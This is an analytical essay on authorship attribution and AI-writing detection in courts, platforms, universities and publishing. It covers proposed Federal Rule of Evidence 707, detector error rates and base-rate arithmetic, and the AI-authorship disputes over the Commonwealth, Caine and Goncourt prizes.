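Rule 702 covers an expert who relies on AI, but it does not clearly cover AI output presented without an expert. Jeffrey Bellin of Vanderbilt Law School argues that no federal rule squarely prevents a detective from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the author of a ransom note. The abstract of his article appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026).

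Proposed Rule 707 would have applied Rule 702's requirements to "machine-generated" evidence. The public could comment from August 2025 to February 2026. Most commenters thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad. Some saw no current problem for the rule to solve, while the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association said that unsupported AI evidence was already appearing, especially in criminal cases.

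The committee's revised draft applies to "artificial intelligence", requires advance notice, and ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. In exceptional circumstances a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. The definition includes any machine-based system that makes predictions for objectives set by humans, so it could arguably cover LambdaG, which predicts words from tables of counts.

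As of December 2026, Rule 707 is a draft with no legal force. The advisory committee took no action on it in May, and the Standing Committee, which supervises the advisory committee, sent it back for further study in June, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. The advisory committee scheduled an October symposium on whether the drafts of Rules 707 and 901(c) were necessary, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. Even if they revive it, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that no version could take effect for more than three years.

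Bellin would instead extend the hearsay rule, which generally stops witnesses from repeating what another person told them, to statements by AI. The detective's testimony would then be inadmissible unless an exception applied. The advisory committee thinks hearsay law fits badly because its remedy is to cross-examine whoever made the statement, and nobody can cross-examine a program. Bellin replies that hearsay law already has well-developed exceptions for deciding which untested statements to admit. For authorship, the reliability approach seems better suited, since the main question about a chatbot's answer is how often such answers are wrong.

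### The case for caution and the reply to it

Mikros argued in December 2025 that language models threaten the assumptions behind authorship evidence, because an examiner can no longer take for granted that one person wrote a text without help. AI detectors have had high false positive rates for people writing in a second language, and writers can defeat some detectors by swapping letters for lookalike characters from other alphabets. Mikros concludes that these uncertainties make it harder to satisfy *Daubert* and *Kumho Tire*, and he calls for tests that measure error and bias across groups of people.

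His concern about differences between groups also applies to older methods. He cites a study in which the same people wrote on the same topics in English and Greek, and attribution was significantly more accurate in English. An error rate measured on English texts is therefore a poor guide to the error rate for a Greek letter, or perhaps for an English letter by a Greek speaker.

Defenders of software can reply that human examiners have been tested even less. A court that excludes a program because it is wrong 10 per cent of the time, but admits a linguist's unmeasured judgement, may be choosing an unknown error rate over a known one. They are right that courts should be consistent, and *Kumho Tire* supports them, since experience does not exempt a witness from scrutiny. But a poor record for human examiners does not make a program reliable. If neither has passed a suitable test, the judge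 can exclude both.

A linguist's habitual error affects only that linguist's cases, while a faulty program can make the same error in every laboratory that uses it. But if the program doesn't change, researchers can measure its faults once and warn everyone, whereas they would have to test each linguist separately. The fairest comparison would test linguists and programs on the same unseen texts, written under conditions like those of the case.

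### Questions for the expert

A judge or lawyer can put these questions to any authorship expert, whether the opinion comes from close reading or from software:

- What are the two hypotheses, and who are the possible authors if the candidate did not write Q?
- How do you know, apart from style, that the candidate wrote every K text without help from another person or an AI tool?
- What did you know about the suspect and the other evidence before you chose your features?
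- When did you add each feature to your list, and which ones did you examine and leave out?
- How common are the shared habits among people who write this kind of text?
- How often have you, or your software, been wrong on texts of this length, genre and language?
- Who ran those tests, and do they have a stake in the method?
- In tests like this case, how often did two texts by different people score as high as Q and K?
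- What happens to your result if you use another reasonable reference population or mask the topic words?
- Which version of the software did you use, and can the other side run it today with the same texts and settings?
- Could the model have seen Q, or the candidate's other writing, during training?
- If you asked a chatbot, how many times did you ask, with what prompts, and what were all the answers?
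- Have you tested your method on imitations and AI rewrites made with current models?
- Did you use AI to write any part of your report, and who checked that part?
- What finding would have made you conclude that someone else wrote Q?

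## Using authorship tools on platforms, in universities and in publishing

Most authorship checks take place outside the courts, where no judge rules on the method and no opposing expert challenges it. Social media companies use authorship tools to look for banned users who have returned under another name, and universities and publishers use them to check whether the person who submitted a text wrote it. The organisation that bought the tool usually interprets the score and decides the penalty. It also tends to check everybody, so even a small error rate produces many wrong accusations.

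### Linking accounts to one person

One person with many accounts can rig votes, post fake reviews or evade a ban. To find such people, a platform could use an authorship tool to compare the writing in every pair of accounts. With 10,000 accounts, there are 10,000 × 9,999 / 2, or 49,995,000, pairs. If the tool wrongly links 0.1 per cent of the pairs written by different people, it produces about 50,000 false links.

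If 500 people on the platform each run two accounts and the tool finds 90 per cent of these pairs, it reports 450 true links among more than 50,000, so fewer than one in a hundred is correct. A likelihood ratio of 900 is strong evidence in a case with two suspects, but here, before the tool compares any accounts, the odds are about 100,000 to 1 against the same person running both accounts in a given pair.

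The errors get worse if the software merges linked accounts into networks. Each account would have about ten false links on average. If these were distributed at random, nearly all 10,000 accounts would end up in a single false network. In practice, people with an ordinary style would probably have most of the false links.

A false positive rate of one in a million would cut the false links to about 50. To show that a tool is that accurate, its developers would need to test it on about three million different-author pairs without a single error. A collection of 2,450 writers supplies that many pairs, but each writer appears in 2,449 of them, so the pairs are not independent and the test would be weaker evidence than one on three million independent pairs.

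Comparing fewer accounts produces fewer false links. If a platform compares only 200 accounts that other evidence already connects, such as a shared device or a habit of voting together, there are 19,900 pairs. An error rate of 0.1% would then produce about 20 false links, which staff can check by hand. That rate has to be measured on accounts similar to the ones being compared.

Even a correct link between two accounts does not prove misconduct. Someone may keep one account for work and another for a support group, and revealing the link could harm them. The same caution applies when language models match accounts by the facts people disclose.

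### Contract cheating

A student who pays someone else to write an essay commits contract cheating. Plagiarism software does not catch this because the essay is new. Researchers have therefore built programs that compare an essay with the student's earlier work and flag a change of style.

The most dangerous error in a criminal case is usually a false match, but when a university checks student essays it is a missed match, where the program fails to recognise a student's own writing. A low false positive rate does not protect students from this error. If a verifier recognises 95 per cent of genuine essays and 2,000 honest students each submit one, 100 of them will come under suspicion.

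Students' writing also changes as they learn, and a lab report differs from a reflective essay. Verifiers performed poorly on this kind of mismatch in the 2022 PAN competition. The earlier essays may not be the student's own either, and a student who has used the same ghostwriter since the first term will look consistent.

A university can collect a supervised writing sample, but an hour's writing in an exam hall compares poorly with an essay that a student polished for a week. Discussing the essay with the student is often more useful. Most students who wrote their own essay can explain why they chose a source or dropped an argument, although nervous students may struggle to.

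### How often AI detectors are wrong

Detectors that classify a text as human or AI-written don't need any of a student's earlier work, so they are easier to use on thousands of people. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) tested three commercial detectors and an older open-source one based on the neural network RoBERTa. They used 1,992 human passages written before 2020: 1,000 extracts from novels, 300 news articles, 200 blog posts, 200 Amazon reviews, 192 résumés and 100 restaurant reviews. Four language models of the time each wrote a matching passage for every human one.

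The table gives the results when each detector labels any text that scores 0.5 or more as AI-written. The last column gives the lowest and highest miss rates across the four language models.

| Detector | Human passages wrongly flagged | AI passages missed |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 1.3–2.7% |
| OriginalityAI | 0.1% | 2.7–37.3% |
| GPTZero | 0.7% | 0.3–2.9% |
| RoBERTa | 95.0% | 0.5–1.8% |

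RoBERTa misses few AI passages because it labels almost everything as AI-written. The researchers also ran the AI passages through StealthGPT, a "humanizer" that rewrites text to escape detection. GPTZero then missed about half or more of them in most genres, while Pangram still caught nearly all the longer ones. On human passages under 50 words, Pangram's false positive rate was zero for blogs and news but reached 2.5 per cent for restaurant reviews.

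Making no errors in 1,992 passages is a good result, but the true error rate could still be as high as about one in 660. Pangram's maker estimates one in 10,000, which this test is too small to confirm. Half the passages came from novels published before 2000, which may be easier to recognise as human than modern essays. The corpus has no student essays, no separate group of second-language writers and no texts that a person and a model wrote together.

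Jabarian and Imas also propose a way to choose a threshold, which they call a policy cap. The institution first decides the highest false positive rate it will accept, then runs the detector on texts it knows humans wrote and sets the threshold to stay within that limit. With a cap of 0.5 per cent and 1,000 human essays, the detector may flag no more than five, so the threshold goes just above the sixth-highest score. Finally, the institution checks how many AI texts the detector misses at that threshold.

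The method allows a fair comparison, because a score of 0.7 from one detector may not mean the same as 0.7 from another. Pangram was the only detector to meet a cap of 0.5 per cent without missing many more AI texts. The researchers also tried a cap of 0.01 per cent, but on 1,992 passages that allows no errors.

A cap on the false-positive rate does not determine what share of flagged students are innocent, because that also depends on how many essays AI wrote. Suppose a university checks 20,000 essays with a detector that wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of human texts and catches 98 per cent of AI texts. If AI wrote a tenth of the essays, the detector catches 1,960 and wrongly flags 90 human-written ones. If AI wrote only one in a hundred, it catches 196 and wrongly flags 99, so a third of the accusations are false. A student who writes 40 essays without AI during a degree would have an 18 per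 cent chance of at least one false flag if the errors were independent. They probably are not, since a student whose natural style resembles AI output may be flagged repeatedly.

### Writers whose prose resembles AI output

Results depend heavily on the choice of detector. The Authors Guild's *Can AI Detectors Be Trusted* describes a test of several detectors on articles published years before AI writing tools existed. Some classified the articles as human-written, but Sidekicker.ai flagged every one, with scores from 71 to 100 per cent. The test included no AI-written texts, so it could not show whether the detectors that passed were accurate or just rarely flagged any text.

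The Authors Guild, which represents professional writers in the US, argues that polished prose is especially likely to be mistaken for AI output because language models learned from it, according to The Decoder's *Authors Guild test finds some AI detectors perfectly identify human writing*. In *Your Text Looks Like from GPT*, Karnaukh makes a similar argument about academic prose, which training, editing and peer review all push towards the same norms. She draws on online accounts by academics who say that others mistook their writing for AI output. These accounts show how such accusations affect people, but they don't measure how common the accusations are.

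Jabarian and Imas's results suggest that the problem is not inevitable, since Pangram wrongly flagged almost none of their edited news articles. Detectors may make more errors on other groups' writing. *Who Writes What* (2025) found that writers' language proficiency and language environment consistently affected detector accuracy, while the effects of gender and academic field depended on the detector. An overall error rate can hide such differences. If a detector wrongly flags five of 1,000 human essays, and four of the five are among the 100 by second-language writers, its error rate is 0.5 per cent overall but 4 per cent for those writers and about 0.1 per cent for everyone else.

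### The Commonwealth and Caine prizes

In May 2026 the magazine *Granta* published the five regional winners of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize. On 18 May Ethan Mollick, a University of Pennsylvania professor who writes about AI, posted that the Caribbean winner, "The Serpent in the Grove" by the Trinidadian writer Jamir Nazir, looked entirely AI-generated (Global Voices, *The serpent in the code*, 2026). *Write Me a Commonwealth Story* (Kejera, 2026) reports that every winning story since 2012 was then submitted to Pangram without the authors' express permission, and that Pangram flagged Nazir's and two others as involving at least some AI.

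The Commonwealth Foundation, which runs the prize, spent a month reviewing the winners. It did not use AI detectors, citing concerns about ownership and consent over unpublished work. Its staff instead asked the regional winners how they had written their stories and examined drafts, notes and time-stamped documents. *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize Update* (Farook, 2026) announced that the Foundation was satisfied that AI had not written any of the winning stories. Nazir won the overall prize on 30 June, from more than 7,800 entries. *Granta* had already ended its partnership with the prize by then.

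The review examined how the stories were written, which a detector cannot do. However, the Foundation had an interest in defending its own prize, and outsiders have only its summary of the evidence. The detector's result is also hard to interpret without knowing how often it wrongly flags this kind of fiction. Testing it on the winners from 2012 to 2022 could provide an estimate, because those stories predate ChatGPT and any flag would be false. But there are only 55 of them, so even if Pangram flagged none, its false-positive rate on such stories could still be about 5 per cent.

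A similar dispute followed in October, when the Zimbabwean writer Simbarashe Kundizeza won the $10,000 Caine Prize for African Writing. *The Atlantic* reported that Pangram had labelled all of his story as AI-generated except a quotation from someone else's poem. Mutsaka (2026) reports in *Caine Prize clears Zimbabwean author of AI writing allegations* that the organisers interviewed him, analysed the metadata of his drafts and let the award stand. The organisers will now require AI declarations from shortlisted writers and the publishers who submit stories.

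Bartlett (2026) reports in *A Zimbabwean writer won a prestigious literary award* that the case has raised questions about racial bias. Bias can arise because the software makes more errors on some people's writing, or because accusers choose to scan some people and not others. Even if the software is equally accurate for everyone, every false flag will fall on an African writer if people scan only African writers.

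### The Goncourt dispute

In the French case, the publisher's own inquiry went against the author. *C'était ça ou mourir* ("It was either that or dying"), a first novel by the Haitian-Canadian writer Thélyson Orélien, was a success in France in the summer of 2026 and a contender for the Prix Goncourt, the country's leading literary prize. On 21 September an anonymous account on X posted Pangram screenshots and claimed that AI had written almost the entire book. The Goncourt Academy removed the novel from its list within four days, as RTL's *Un roman écrit avec l'IA ?* (2026) reported.

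De Vignemont (2026), in *The French Far Right Has Opened Pangram's Box*, writes that newsrooms tried other detectors and got conflicting results, but the Academy's president, Philippe Claudel, later said that all the detectors agreed, according to RTL's *Tout convergeait, quels que soient les détecteurs* (2026). Agreement would be weaker evidence than it seems, because detectors trained on similar texts are likely to make similar mistakes. The Academy also had the other listed novels checked, and Claudel said they had passed except for a few trivial traces. He did not name the books concerned.

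De Vignemont argues that the accusation was political. *Le Figaro* identified the person behind the account as Samuel Fitoussi, one of its columnists and a critic of "woke" culture, who said he had worked with others. His motives may explain why he picked a novel about migration by a Black immigrant, but they are irrelevant to whether the claim was true.

Orélien denied it, saying that he had started the book in 2017, finished a first draft in 2019 and used AI only for research. A reliably dated file from 2019 would have been strong evidence, since no chatbot of that time could have written the novel. Glorieux (2026) reports in *Allégations d'IA* that Orélien and his Canadian publisher, Les Éditions du Boréal, began assembling a record of how he had written the book, but that he stopped in October.

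Boréal then commissioned an outside analysis of the manuscript's different versions. The analysis found "AI markers" in some documents' metadata, according to The Canadian Press' *Publisher cuts ties with Quebec author* (2026). Boréal dropped Orélien and cancelled further printings, but admitted it would probably never know how much AI had contributed. Orélien had admitted plagiarism in earlier work, which damaged his credibility but did not show who wrote the novel. On 22 October he still maintained that he had written it himself.

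The metadata is better evidence than the Pangram score because it concerns how this book was made. It doesn't show whether AI drafted chapters or was used on the files in some smaller way. In each of these three disputes, a detector result prompted the inquiry, but the working files mattered more to the outcome.

### Journalists who name anonymous writers

Newspapers have also used stylometry to identify anonymous writers. In February 2022 the *New York Times* reported two studies of the anonymous posts signed "Q" that had launched the QAnon conspiracy movement in 2017. The Swiss company OrphAnalytics did one, and the French researchers Florian Cafiero and Jean-Baptiste Camps did the other. Both teams concluded that Paul Furber, a South African software developer, had written the early posts, and that Ron Watkins, an administrator of the message board where the later ones appeared, had then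 taken over.

Both men denied it. Furber accepted that the styles were alike, but said that he and other followers had begun to write like Q. This is a serious objection, because known texts written after an influential writer appears may show imitation rather than shared authorship. The researchers answered that their material included Furber's tweets from the first days of Q, when there was little to copy.

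Two teams using different methods reached the same answer about who wrote the QAnon posts, which makes a chance result less likely. But they compared a limited list of possible authors, so they could not rule out someone who was not on it. Nobody has confirmed the attribution, whereas the *Sunday Times* got confirmation from J. K. Rowling's agent when it suspected that she was Robert Galbraith. A newspaper that names a private person on such evidence can do lasting damage, and no court will test the claim unless that person can afford to sue.

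### The case for using the tools

Refusing to use any tool also harms people. In the example of 20,000 essays, a university without a detector might leave 2,000 AI-written ones unchallenged, and students who did their own work would compete against those essays for grades. A platform that never compares accounts makes it easier to post fake reviews or harass someone from ten accounts. The organisers of a short story prize cannot interview all 7,800 entrants, so if they want any check, they must choose whom to interview.

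People also accuse writers of using AI without running any detection software. Readers of "The Serpent in the Grove" pointed to phrases that they thought sounded like a chatbot, and nobody knows how often such readers are wrong. Jabarian and Imas note that people with expertise in AI can recognise its writing, but that nobody can hire enough of them to screen everything. A detector may be fairer than a lecturer's hunch if its error rate has been measured.

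Critics of detectors can reply that universities have other checks, such as supervised exams or discussing essays with a random sample of students. These take staff time, and an exam can't replace a dissertation. The strongest case for a tool is that it can help staff decide where to spend that time, but this case weakens quickly if they treat its score as a verdict.

### What institutions owe the people they judge

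Before people submit their work, they should know which tool the institution uses to check it, what score leads to an inquiry and whether the tool's provider keeps their text. They also need a clear rule about AI. It is unclear whether "no AI" covers research, translation or correcting grammar, so a writer who used AI for one of these can sign a declaration in good faith and still face an accusation.

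An institution should state an error rate measured on writing like the texts it checks. A university can set a policy cap using essays from before late 2022, then measure the error rate separately for second-language writers. It should repeat the measurement whenever the company updates the detector. Jabarian and Imas recommend regular published audits, like the stress tests that regulators run on banks. An institution could also publish how many people it flagged each year and how many it later cleared.

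An institution must let the accused reply before it imposes a penalty or makes the accusation public. The Authors Guild asks publishers to disclose their methods and always give authors this chance. It is harder to reply to a score that nobody can explain, and Max Spero, Pangram's chief executive, has acknowledged that the company cannot say in detail why its detector flags a text. The accused can still ask the institution to run the detector on essays they wrote before chatbots existed, to see whether it flags those too.

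No institution should punish anyone on the basis of an authorship score alone. Drafts, version histories, notes and interviews can corroborate or contradict the score, and a platform can also check login times and devices. Whoever examines this evidence should ideally not know the score, to avoid contextual bias. A cheat can create a version history by retyping a chatbot's essay line by line. Missing drafts are not proof of guilt, since an honest writer may work on paper or lose a laptop. Institutions can reduce this problem by telling people in advance to keep their drafts.

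Institutions can also delay a penalty until they have examined the evidence. Boréal suspended its promotion of Orélien's novel in September and ended the relationship a month later, after the analysis of the files. The Goncourt Academy had less time because it had a prize to award that autumn, but it could have asked for earlier versions of the manuscript before telling the public that a machine had probably written most of the book.
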